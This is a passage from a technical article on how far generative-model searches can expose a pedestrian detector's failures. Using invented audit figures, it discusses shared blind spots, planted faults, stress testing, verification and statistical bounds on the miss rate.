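The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice the programs fail together more often than this. When one program fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too.

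The effect can be very large. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), gives an invented example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplying the failure rates of two such programs gives about 0.003% for how often both fail together, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller generalised the model to teams that use different development methods. Each method has its own θ, and the variance becomes a covariance. The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are difficult under one method are easy under the other. The 2001 review finds no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and concludes that engineers must measure the dependence between failures.

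### Calculating the overlap

A generator and a detector do different jobs, but the same formula applies. Let θ(x) be the chance that the detector misses a pedestrian in a scene of kind x, and φ(x) the chance that the generator cannot reproduce such a scene. If the two events are independent within each kind of scene, then

E[θφ] = E[θ]E[φ] + Cov(θ, φ)

where the averages are over the operating distribution. The left-hand side is the share of real scenes that the detector misses and the generator cannot reproduce. Dividing it by E[θ] gives the share of all misses that the search cannot reach:

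E[θφ]/E[θ] = E[φ] + Cov(θ, φ)/E[θ]

Suppose that 99% of scenes are common and 1% are rare. The following invented figures show what would happen in a million scenes.

| Kind of scene | Scenes | θ | φ | Misses | Misses the generator cannot reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 990,000 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 990 | 40 |
| Rare | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 2,990 | 1,840 |

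The generator cannot reproduce 1,840 of the 2,990 misses, or about 62%. If the two gaps were independent, the figure would be about 5%, or 145 misses. The covariance of 0.0017 is more than half the overall miss rate of 0.003, so it is not negligible despite its small size.

In this example, the generator reproduces 95% of all scenes, the same share as in the invented audit, but only 38% of the scenes the detector misses. A generator can therefore reproduce most ordinary images even when a search using it cannot reach most of the detector's failures.

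The real overlap could be larger or smaller, because dividing scenes into two kinds is crude. Among wheelchair users, for instance, those in unusual chairs may be both the hardest for the detector to find and the hardest for the generator to draw, which would make the overlap larger.

The table also shows that a generator trained on the detector's data can still reproduce 950 of the 990 misses in common scenes. A detector may miss a man in a dark coat in front of a dark shop window, or put one box around two overlapping people, even if its training data contain thousands of similar scenes. The generator can still produce these scenes because it has plenty of examples too, and the layout map tells it where to put the man, while the detector has to find him. Such a generator can expose real failures wherever data are plentiful but confusing, and once a person has checked them, they are as useful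 as failures from any other source. Sharing data mainly weakens what the company can conclude when the search finds no failures.

### Evidence on shared training data

Researchers could test for shared blind spots directly by training one generator on the same data as the detector and another on an equal amount of separate data, then comparing how many of the detector's real misses each generator can reproduce. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for driving, so the evidence is indirect.

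Some of the evidence for shared blind spots comes from comparing classifiers. Wiles and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models trained on ImageNet make similar mistakes. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared classifiers of similar accuracy and found that their errors became less correlated as their training methods diverged. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022), language models pretrained on different datasets disagreed more than models pretrained on the same one, even when they were about equally accurate. These results fit the idea that shared data leads to shared errors. But they compare models that do the same job, and a generator's failure to draw something is a different kind of error from a classifier's wrong label.

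Some of a generator's blind spots don't come from its training data. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined four image generators, all trained on the web image collection LAION-5B or on data derived from it, and found blind spots specific to individual models, such as bird feeders for one and glossy DVDs for another. A second generator can therefore fill some of the first one's gaps even if both learned from the same images.

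Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) make the best case that sharing data can be harmless in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*. They trained a GAN on the same images as a set of classifiers and measured each classifier's accuracy on the GAN's output. These scores predicted the classifiers' accuracy on real test images well, with R² values of 0.80 and 0.92 on two collections of small photographs (a perfect prediction would give 1). The researchers found this surprising because GANs are prone to mode collapse.

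But leaving out a group that makes up 1% of the test images could change the average accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also left out two datasets, of flowers and pets, because they were too small and their classes too uneven for standard GAN training. Those two datasets are the ones most like the company's three recordings of wheelchair users.

Medical imaging shows a similar contrast between averages and small groups. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested a disease classifier on 16,761 real image slices and the same number of generated ones. Overall recall differed by less than 1% between the two sets, but how well the generated images could replace real ones for a demographic group depended on the group's size.

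The experiment closest to a direct test used tabular data, such as census and hospital records. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) usually trains the generator on data held out from the predictive model under test, but in an additional experiment it used the predictive model's own training data. Although the researchers acknowledged that this could bias the results, the estimates for minority groups were still mostly more accurate than those from small real test sets. Sharing data therefore doesn't make generated tests useless. However, these groups were present in the training data, so the experiment cannot show what happens to events that were absent.

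### Withholding a condition from training

Since the published evidence is indirect, the invented company can deliberately create a blind spot and see whether its search finds it. The blind spot must involve a condition common enough to provide plenty of real test images. The company chooses open umbrellas, which appear in 30 of its 750 recordings.

The engineers train two new versions of the detector. One learns from the 720 recordings without umbrellas. The other learns from the full set minus 30 randomly chosen recordings without umbrellas, so that both versions have the same amount of data. They train two versions of the generator in the same way. They then run each detector on 500 real images of people with umbrellas, each from a different trip and none used in training, to measure how often it misses these people. Finally, for each of the four detector-generator pairings, they search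 2,000 generated images for misses, using instructions that ask for a person with an open umbrella. A miss counts only if a reviewer can see both the person and the umbrella.

| Umbrellas in the detector's data | Umbrellas in the generator's data | Misses in 500 real images | Misses in 2,000 generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 90 | 214 |
| No | No | 90 | 0 |

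The detector trained without umbrellas misses 18% of the real umbrella images. The search exposes this problem immediately when it uses a generator that has learned to draw umbrellas. It finds nothing with the other generator, because only 6 of the 2,000 generated images contain a recognisable umbrella. A tester who saw only those 2,000 images could not distinguish this detector from the one that missed none of the real umbrella images.

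The comparison between the last two rows matters most because they use the same detector and differ only in the generator's data. If the generator trained without umbrellas had also exposed many misses, the company would have learned that this kind of gap in the recordings was less serious than it feared. Results vary between training runs, so the engineers should repeat the training before relying on a small difference.

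The test has some limits. If either model starts from an encoder or generator pretrained on data containing millions of umbrellas, removing the 30 recordings doesn't remove everything the model has learned about umbrellas. A condition that is absent may also behave differently from one that is merely rare, so the engineers could repeat the test with three umbrella recordings left in, to match the number for wheelchair users. Finally, a result for umbrellas may not apply to people lying on the road, who differ from upright pedestrians in shape as well as in frequency, and the company has no recordings of them to withhold.

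### Reproducing real misses

The withholding test shows that a shared blind spot can hide failures from this search, but not how many of the detector's actual failures are hidden. The company can estimate this by collecting real images the detector gets wrong and trying to reproduce them with the reconstruction procedure it applied to ordinary images.

This avoids a difficulty in the theory. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that estimating θ(x) for a particular input would take many independently developed programs, which nobody has in practice. The company can estimate E[θφ]/E[θ] directly, without knowing θ or φ for each kind of scene, from the share of real misses that it fails to reproduce, provided that the sample represents the misses that occur on the road.

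The source of the misses therefore matters. Yao and colleagues also start from real failures. In each round they take the 75 nuScenes validation scenes on which their detector did worst, and edit similar training scenes to address those weaknesses. This is a sensible way to decide what to generate, but all of those failures are already in nuScenes, and the invented company needs misses from its own city.

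The test uses 200 of the detector's misses, each involving a different pedestrian, from recordings that neither model used in training. Copies of these images must meet the same criteria as copies of ordinary images. One criterion is that the detector's confidence stays on the same side of 0.5, so the copy of a miss must also be a miss.

The generator reproduces 80 of the 200 failures, so the reproduction rate among failures is e = 0.40, compared with 0.95 for ordinary images. The 95% margin of sampling error for e is about seven percentage points. In 75 of the 120 unsuccessful cases, the reviewer finds the wrong kind of person, the wrong posture or nobody in the copy. In the other 45, the copy looks right to the reviewer, but the detector's response is too different, usually because it now finds the person. The generator has probably smoothed away whatever made the original difficult, such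 as low contrast or a partly hidden outline.

The 0.40 figure may still be too high, because the company can test only the misses it knows about. It learned of these 200 because the lidar or a safety operator detected the pedestrian, or the detector itself did a moment later. The sample excludes pedestrians who were never detected and situations the test vehicles have never encountered. If those cases are stranger than the known ones, the generator probably reproduces even fewer of them.

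The 80 successful copies are also informative because they are generated images in which the detector misses a pedestrian, and the company's search of 40,000 images had found none.

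## Checking whether the search would have found a failure

The generator can produce the failures in those 80 copies, but the search missed them. To find out why, the engineers keep the instruction behind each copy, draw 100 new latent vectors for it and run the detector on the resulting images. The detector misses the pedestrian in 31 of the 8,000 images, even though the sampling was not guided towards failures. The layout maps for these copies came from real street images, with parked vans, railings and groups of people. The engineers' own 200 layouts mostly show one or two people with clear space around them. The search missed these failures largely because nobody had asked for crowded scenes, so a better way of choosing latent vectors would not have helped much.

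A search can also have a suitable instruction and still choose its latent vectors badly. How likely that is depends on the search method.

### What each search method leaves unvisited

Random sampling draws latent vectors in the ordinary way and ignores the score. It is equally likely to find equally common failures, but it needs a huge number of samples to find rare ones. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) used it to collect 1,000 failures of a controller for a simulated lunar lander. The controller failed about once in 1.8 million landings, so they needed two billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core.

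Optimisation over latent vectors, which the invented company uses, tends to miss failures unless the score falls gradually towards them. Using several scores at once can create another gap. Pareto optimisation, a common way of doing this, keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, point out that with two scores the surviving candidates form a curve, while the failures usually fill an area. In their automated parking example, the scores were the car's distance from a pedestrian and its speed at the closest point. Such a search favours the closest and fastest encounters and can miss slower ones that also count as failures.

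Sorokin and colleagues tested this on the parking system and on a classifier of handwritten digits. They ran each system on an even grid of inputs to obtain a reference set of failures, then measured how far each reference failure was from the nearest one a search had found. None of the three Pareto-based methods covered the failures better than random sampling. *TESTNAV* (2026) reports that Pareto search did better than random search in a test of combined image distortions, scoring 0.704 against 0.510 for how quickly it recovered the known set of configurations on the Pareto curve. Pareto search is designed to find those configurations, so the two results are compatible. The first is more relevant to a tester who wants to know about all failures.

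Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure, usually over a series of time steps. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system. At each step t, a reinforcement learning program chooses a disturbance aₜ, such as a change to the camera image. It tries to

maximise p(a₁) × p(a₂) × … × p(a_T), subject to the run ending in a failure

where p(aₜ) is the probability of the disturbance. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, used AST on a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The disturbances could change each pixel by at most 3.5% of the brightness range. When the researchers tried 5,000 random changes at every step and kept the most effective, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centreline. AST, using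 a program that calculates the most harmful change, steered it off the taxiway, more than 10 metres from the centre. It did so by turning the aircraft right and then sharply left, crossing the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes.

AST misses less likely failures. On the lunar lander, 91% of the disturbances it produced after training caused a failure, but by Naeem and colleagues' coverage measure, they covered only 3% of the 1,000 reference failures. Delecki and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model to generate failures, and it covered 88% with the same number of simulations.

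Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, defend the focus on the single most likely failure by noting that its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound holds only if the program found the most likely failure, and it applies to each failure separately, not to their total probability. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 others that are each half as likely still add up to 0.5%.

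When AST runs on a learned generator, it estimates how likely a failure is from the generator's probabilities. If the generator produces wheelchair users at a tenth of their real frequency, AST underestimates the likelihood of a failure involving one by a factor of ten.

### Limits on latent vectors

Truncating the latent vectors to avoid broken images can remove failures even when it excludes few ordinary draws. In a small test problem from Delecki and colleagues, two numbers are normally distributed, and a failure occurs when the first is above 3 or below −3 and the second is above 3. This happens about once in 270,000 draws. If a tester limits both numbers to between −2.5 and 2.5, the search still includes 97.5% of ordinary draws but excludes every failure.

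Limits on individual numbers are even riskier when there are many of them. An ordinary draw falls outside ±3 only 0.27% of the time, but a latent vector of 5,600 numbers, the size in the earlier reconstruction example, contains about 15 such values on average. Limiting every number to ±3 would therefore exclude practically every ordinary vector. Limiting the sum of squares avoids this problem, although it still excludes any image that needs an unusual vector. The company can use part of its budget to search outside the limits and have reviewers discard the broken images. This takes more time but doesn't remove rare images in advance.

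### Planting failures in the detector

A failed search can't show by itself whether the search was able to find failures. Engineers can check this by running the same search, with the same budget, on a detector they know to be faulty. The share of known failures it finds is an estimate of the search power, s.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) made a comparable measurement in *Where World Models Break*. They searched 12,016 possible starting conditions of a simulated object-pushing task for ones in which a world model's predictions went badly wrong. Each search could try only 64 conditions, and they ran each method 64 times. Random search found a severe failure in 10.9% of runs, a standard optimiser in 40.6%, and their own method, BasinLens, in 54.7%. The gap between the last two could be chance. Even with BasinLens, a single search would have missed every severe failure 45% of the time.

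In the invented audit, two engineers make 40 faulty copies of the detector. They retrain each copy on images in which people in one condition, such as wearing a yellow raincoat beside a parked van, have no bounding boxes, so the copy learns to ignore them. They then explicitly ask the generator for that condition and check that the images show it and that the copy misses most of the people in them. Without this check, the test couldn't separate the limits of the search from those of the generator. The colleagues who run the search don't know which conditions the engineers chose, and they keep the original 200 instructions.

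The two engineers also generate a million ordinary images from those instructions and run every copy on them to measure how often its planted failure appears without guidance. They choose ten failures at each of four frequencies.

| Frequency in ordinary samples | Planted | Found by the search | Expected from 40,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
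| 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 7 | 3.3 |
| All | 40 | 36 | 31.9 |

The search finds 36 of the 40 planted failures, so s = 0.90. With only 40 tests, the 95% interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.97. The guidance helps mainly with the rarest group, and random sampling would have found most of the others.

The 0.90 depends on the mixture of failures that the engineers planted. If each of the 40 had appeared once in 100,000 samples, the result would probably have been nearer 0.7, and the test provides no evidence about failures that are a hundred times rarer. Retraining may also make planted failures easier to find than natural ones. The copy's confidence probably falls gradually as a coat becomes more yellow, and the search can follow that fall. If the engineers used a rule that deleted the box whenever a yellow raincoat appeared, the score would not fall beforehand, and the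 search might do no better than random sampling.

The figure also applies only to scenes that the 200 instructions can produce. The 80 reproduced misses came from more crowded layouts, and the search found none of them. The company therefore records s = 0.90 together with the instructions, the budget and the frequencies of the planted failures.

### A proof that covers every permitted latent vector

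The most thorough search misses nothing, and verification programs can achieve this for small neural networks by calculating guaranteed limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. They cannot cover "every image of a runway", because nobody can define that set mathematically. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced that set with the images that a generator can produce.

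They studied the taxiing network that Julian and colleagues developed. The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of one runway and each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two latent variables. The researchers meant the latent variables to represent differences between places along the runway, such as whether a centreline dash is visible.

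Katz and colleagues joined the generator to the controller, which gave them a single network that turns those four numbers into a steering command. They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification program calculated the lowest and highest steering command that could result from any state in the cell and any permitted latent values. From these limits they worked out every cell the aircraft could reach one step later. They then worked backwards from the cells that lie off the runway:

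F(c) = max F(c′), over all cells c′ reachable from c

F is 1 for every cell off the runway. If F(c) = 0, no sequence of generated images can lead the aircraft off the runway from cell c. If F(c) = 1, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated limits are wider than the true ones.

The proof covers every starting position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. For headings within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the controller also brings the aircraft close to the centre within 16 seconds and keeps it there.

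This guarantee covers only images in the generator's permitted range, and images outside it can still cause a failure. AST had already found small pixel changes that sent an aircraft using the same network off the taxiway, and the generator doesn't make such changes. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different sets of images.

Katz and colleagues also restricted both latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, rather than the generator's full range of −1 to 1, because values near the edge often produced images with visible faults. The values are uniformly distributed, so this excluded 36% of the samples the generator would ordinarily produce. They report that the restriction hardly affected how closely the generator could match the training images.

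Their work also shows how mode collapse can undermine a proof. The first GAN they trained was unsuitable for most verification programs, so they trained two simpler generators to replace it. The one trained to copy the first GAN's images worked well. The other, trained to fool that GAN's discriminator, appeared to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof based on this second generator could have been mathematically correct but would have covered few or no images with a visible dash.

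Katz and colleagues could detect this collapse by measuring the distance from each training image to the closest image in the generator's range. A verification program found the closest image, so a weak search could not explain a poor match. But all the training images came from the same short stretch of runway. A generator could match them all perfectly and still be unable to produce snow, skid marks or a runway with different paint. The paper leaves other weather and other times of day to future work.

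### What such a proof assumes about the generator

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, set out the assumptions explicitly. They call a classifier δ-correct if, for every category c,

P(C(G_c(z)) = c) ≥ 1 − δ

where G_c is a generator for that category, z is random noise and C is the classifier. For this to be informative about real images, they assume that the generator makes a wide variety of images and that almost all are realistic. For a stronger version, which also requires correct answers for all nearby noise vectors, they assume that a small change in the noise makes a small change in the image.

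The paper tests realism by showing 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96. It tests the effect of small changes by moving through the latent space in small steps and looking at the images. For variety, it relies mainly on the general success of GANs, although variety is the assumption that matters most when a search finds nothing.

Their experiments also show how much the generator's training data can matter. One classifier scored 98.9% on images from a GAN trained on ordinary digits, but only 92.8% on images from a GAN also trained on rotated, slanted and shifted copies. In another test, two GANs trained on separate halves of a dataset gave much the same results. Fijalkow and Gupta take this as a sign that the choice of generator makes little difference, but the two halves probably lack the same things, so the agreement can't rule out a gap that both GANs share.

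In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) turned similar assumptions into conditions that engineers can measure. They started from pairs of images, such as photographs of the same room under different lighting. A generator g takes one image x and a latent vector z and produces an altered version of x. The learned set contains every image g(z, x) where z has length at most ε.

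Wong and Kolter's "necessary subset" condition requires that, for each real pair, some permitted latent vector z brings the generated image within δ of the second photograph. Their "sufficient likelihood" condition requires that the generator also gives the second photograph a high enough probability. A generator can meet the first condition and fail the second if it can produce the right lighting but almost never does. They prove that a conditional VAE meets both conditions if it is trained well enough. On the lighting pairs, the average error was 0.006 for the best permitted latent vector they found and 0.049 for random ones.

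The invented company could apply both conditions to pairs of images from its own streets, such as the same crossing in dry weather and in rain. Passing would be evidence about rain at such crossings, but not about snow unless some of the pairs showed snow.

### Larger verification work

Other researchers have verified larger systems, usually by restricting what they check. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, handled networks with nearly 100,000 neurons, but checked only the images generated along a straight line between two latent vectors, such as images of a head turning from one side to the other. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) covers all latent values of a GAN but only a random sample of starting states, so its guarantee for the starting states is statistical.

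In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) extended the method of Katz and colleagues to an emergency braking system with 32 by 32 pixel images. They calculated several time steps together so that less error accumulated. Their method was still inconclusive for 38% of the 10,000 cells. They state that safety with the GAN's images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

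*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) proved 6,536 cells of the same greyscale problem safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Random sampling of starting states and latent values found most of the failures. Sampling finds failures more easily here than in the company's search because only a few numbers describe each scene.

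For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a small world model whose latent variables represent physical conditions such as lighting. A proof over a range of latent values covers a stated range of conditions, which is much easier to interpret than a range of arbitrary noise. They have settled more than 80% of the cells so far. Both training and test images came from a simulator, and no formal guarantee links the world model to a real camera.

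Researchers can still verify only tiny generators. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a conflict between the variety that latent variables provide and the tight sets of images that a verification program needs. In the invented audit, a pedestrian 60 pixels tall would not fit in a 32 by 32 image. If a future program could check every latent vector and instruction that the company's generator accepts, s would rise from 0.90 to 1, but the generator would still fail to reproduce 60% of the detector's known misses.

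## Calculating what a failed search says about real driving

The invented company still needs to know how often the detector will miss a pedestrian on the city's streets, and whether it has a serious failure that nobody has noticed yet. Corso and colleagues treat estimating a failure probability and finding a failure as separate tasks. A search that finds nothing bears differently on each question.

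The rate matters partly because of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) summarises the standard as requiring developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk of unknown scenarios is low enough.

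### A bound on the miss rate

To calculate a miss rate, the company needs images drawn at random from the generator, not images that a search has picked. Let q(F) be the share of the generator's images in which the detector misses someone. The chance that n random draws contain no miss is (1 − q(F))ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q(F) is about 3/n. If n random draws contain no miss, then q(F) is at most 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

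Getting from the generator to the road takes one more step. Call a real image covered if it is at most M times rarer in the generator's output than on the road, so that p(x) ≤ M × q(x). All other real images together make up the uncovered mass, u. Then

p(F and covered) ≤ M × q(F and covered) ≤ M × q(F)

p(F and uncovered) ≤ u

Adding the two lines gives the bound:

P_p(failure) ≤ M × P_q(failure) + uncovered mass

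Here P_p(failure) is the miss rate on the road, p(F), and P_q(failure) is the miss rate in the generator's output, q(F).

The company draws 10,000 images at random from its 200 instructions, and the detector misses nobody. So q(F) is at most 0.0003. If M is 5 and the uncovered mass is 0.05, the miss rate on the road is at most 5 × 0.0003 + 0.05 = 0.0515, or 5.15%. A million draws without a miss would lower the bound on q(F) to 0.000003, but the bound on the miss rate would still be about 5.0%.

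Fewer than 60 real images, each from a different trip and none with a miss, would support the same claim. The bound is this weak because it counts every uncovered image as a miss. That is surely too pessimistic, but the company can't assume that the detector does as well on uncovered images as on covered ones, because the two models may share blind spots.

The company can choose M. A larger M lets more of the rare images count as covered, which shrinks the uncovered mass, but it also multiplies the uncertainty about q(F). The bound changes with M as follows, using invented values for the uncovered mass.

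| M | Uncovered mass | Bound after 10,000 draws | Bound after a million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5.15% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 2% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 16% | 1.15% |

Extra draws help mainly by letting the company use a larger M. The bound can't fall below the share of real images that the generator never produces, no matter how many draws the company makes.

### Where M and the uncovered mass would come from

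M is rarely known in practice. The theorem of Shen and colleagues has a constant c that limits how much rarer an image can be in the generator's output than in the distribution behind the training data, which corresponds to M = 1/c. But the theorem doesn't give the value of c for a particular generator, and the training distribution may differ from real driving. If an event is four times rarer in that distribution than in the city, and the generator makes it five times rarer again, M has to be at least 20.

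Counting objects in real and generated images gives a rough estimate of M for each kind of person, but it doesn't show whether the generated examples are as difficult as the real ones. A generator could draw wheelchair users at the right rate but always in good light. M would then be close to 1 for wheelchair users as a group but very large for wheelchair users at dusk.

Recall is only a rough estimate of the covered share. It estimates the fraction of real images that lie within the generator's support, however unlikely the generator is to produce them. This means 1 minus recall estimates the uncovered share for an unlimited M, so using it with M = 5 makes the bound too low. The nearest-neighbour calculation of recall adds further error.

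The company's reproduction rate for ordinary images, 0.95, has a similar problem. The uncovered mass for the 10,000 draws is probably well above the remaining 0.05. The engineers took the layouts for the reconstructions from real street images, but the draws came from the company's own 200 instructions, which rarely specify a crowded street.

Published figures suggest that the uncovered mass can be large even for a powerful generator. The classifier that Wiles and colleagues tested misclassified 0.11% of generated Persian cats but 16% of real ones. If M were 5, at least 15% of the real photographs would be uncovered. The 16% figure probably comes from about 50 photographs, so the true error rate on real cats could be half that or nearly double.

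Testers can also compare miss rates on real and generated images directly. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose such a check for driving simulators. In their made-up example, 500 real scenarios contain 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones contain 45 (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by at most two percentage points, but reach only 83%. Doubling the simulated scenarios raises the confidence to 91%. The simulator passes only after its developers improve it, because extra runs reduce the random error in the simulated rate but not the simulator's bias.

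Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the check is weak for rare failures. A small real sample will usually contain none, so a generator that cannot produce any will match it perfectly.

### Why a guided search gives no rate

The company's main search examined 40,000 images, but it does not establish that q(F) is below 0.0075%, the bound the rule of three would give for that many independent draws from q without a failure. The images are not independent draws because the search chose each new latent vector based on earlier scores. They may come from a few small regions where the score happened to be low.

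A steered search can produce a rate, through a method called importance sampling, if the tester knows how much the steering changed the odds of each image. Suppose a tester draws dusk scenes 50 times as often as they occur on the road, and 10,000 draws include 40 misses at dusk. Each miss then counts as one fiftieth, so the estimated rate of misses at dusk is 40/(50 × 10,000), or 0.008% of all images. Zhao and colleagues note that the tester must know the sampling distribution or be able to approximate it. For the company's search program, the probability of arriving at a given image is hard to calculate.

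Software testers have met the same difficulty in fuzzing, where a program feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. Many fuzzers use feedback from earlier inputs to choose the next ones. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially underestimate the risk that remains after this kind of fuzzing. The fuzzer's chance of hitting a particular error goes up as feedback accumulates, but the estimators treat it as constant. A tester who relies on them may stop orders of magnitude too early.

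### Whether a serious failure exists

A guided search is better suited to the company's other question, which is about failures it has not yet recognised, beyond the 200 real misses it knows of. The company counts a kind of scene as a serious failure if the shuttles will meet it in the city, it is not among the known problems, and the detector misses at least half of the pedestrians in it.

If such a failure exists, the search can find it only if the generator is able to produce it, which has probability e. It must then actually find it, which has probability s. The chance that the search finds the failure is e × s, so

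P(failed search | a serious failure exists) = 1 − e × s

If no serious failure exists, the search is certain to find none, provided that reviewers discard the false alarms. Bayes' rule then gives

P(a serious failure exists | failed search) = π(1 − es) / (π(1 − es) + 1 − π)

where π is the prior, the probability the company gave to a serious failure before searching. The company sets π at 50%, because later road tests exposed a serious failure in four of its eight earlier detectors.

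The planted failures gave s = 0.90. The value of e could be 0.95, based on ordinary images, or 0.40, based on real misses. If e = 0.95, the chance that the search would overlook an existing failure is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145, and a failed search lowers the probability of a serious failure from 50% to 13%. If e = 0.40, the chance of overlooking it is 1 − (0.90 × 0.40) = 0.64, and the probability falls only to 39%.

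The company should use 0.40, because the formula requires the probability that the generator produces an image *given that the detector fails on it*. The rate for ordinary images doesn't measure this, since the detector handles most of them well. The choice matters because the two rates the company measured are far apart. They would be about the same if an image's difficulty for one model were unrelated to its difficulty for the other.

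The result depends heavily on both e and the prior. All the figures below assume s = 0.90.

| Prior | e = 0.95 | e = 0.70 | e = 0.40 | e = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 13% | 27% | 39% | 48% |
| 90% | 57% | 77% | 85% | 89% |

By contrast, s hardly matters when e is low. With e = 0.40 and a prior of 50%, even a perfect search would lower the probability only to 37.5%, so spending the company's budget on a better search program would reduce it by at most 1.5 percentage points. Raising e from 0.40 to 0.80 would lower the probability to 22%.

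Four cases out of eight are weak evidence for the prior. Zhao and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only partial prior knowledge and takes the most pessimistic answer consistent with it. If the company would commit only to a prior between 30% and 70%, it would have to report 60%, the result for a prior of 70%.

The calculation also requires e and s to refer to the same failures. The company measured s in scenes produced by its 200 instructions, but the real misses that the generator could copy came from more crowded layouts, and the search found none of them. If an unrecognised failure also occurs in a crowded scene, s for that failure is close to zero and the probability stays near 50%. The 39% figure is right only if the instructions cover everything the generator can reproduce, and the company's instructions did not.

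The calculation also assumes the detector has either one serious failure or none. A failed search is stronger evidence against many failures than against one. If there were five failures and the search had an independent 36% chance of finding each, it would miss all of them only 11% of the time. But five failures that the generator cannot draw for the same reason, such as missing codes in the layout map, are no easier to find than one.

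### Kinds of event that nobody has seen yet

Both e = 0.40 and the coverage list come from events that the company knows about. How much of the traffic consists of kinds of event it has never recorded? A formula usually credited to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates this from the rarest things in a sample:

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. To see why it works, remove one observation at random. The rest of the sample lacks that kind of event only if it occurred once, and the chance of having picked such an observation is f₁/n.

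An example from Koopman (2018), a specialist in automated vehicle safety, shows why this quantity matters. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average. There could be 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring every 100 million miles, or 100,000 kinds, each occurring every 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises either way. If there are 100 kinds, the testers see each about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they see only 1% of them, and fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

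These two situations produce the same total number of surprises but different Good-Turing estimates. With 100 kinds, the testers would expect to see hardly any kind exactly once. With 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only ones of their kind, so the estimate would be that 99% of future surprises will be of a new kind. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards follow such a heavy-tailed pattern, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost more than any company can afford.

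The invented company applies the formula to its 2,000 ordinary images, classifying each by the nearest pedestrian. The result depends on how finely it divides the images into classes.

| Variables used | Possible kinds | Kinds seen once | Estimated share of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of person | 8 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Kind of person, posture and light | 160 | 24 | 1.2% |
| All six on the coverage list | 7,680 | 420 | 21% |

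None of these rows is the correct one. The detector's performance probably doesn't depend on every combination of the six variables, but it may well depend on something that isn't on the list. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging categories can only raise the number of examples in each, so a coarse list understates the gap.

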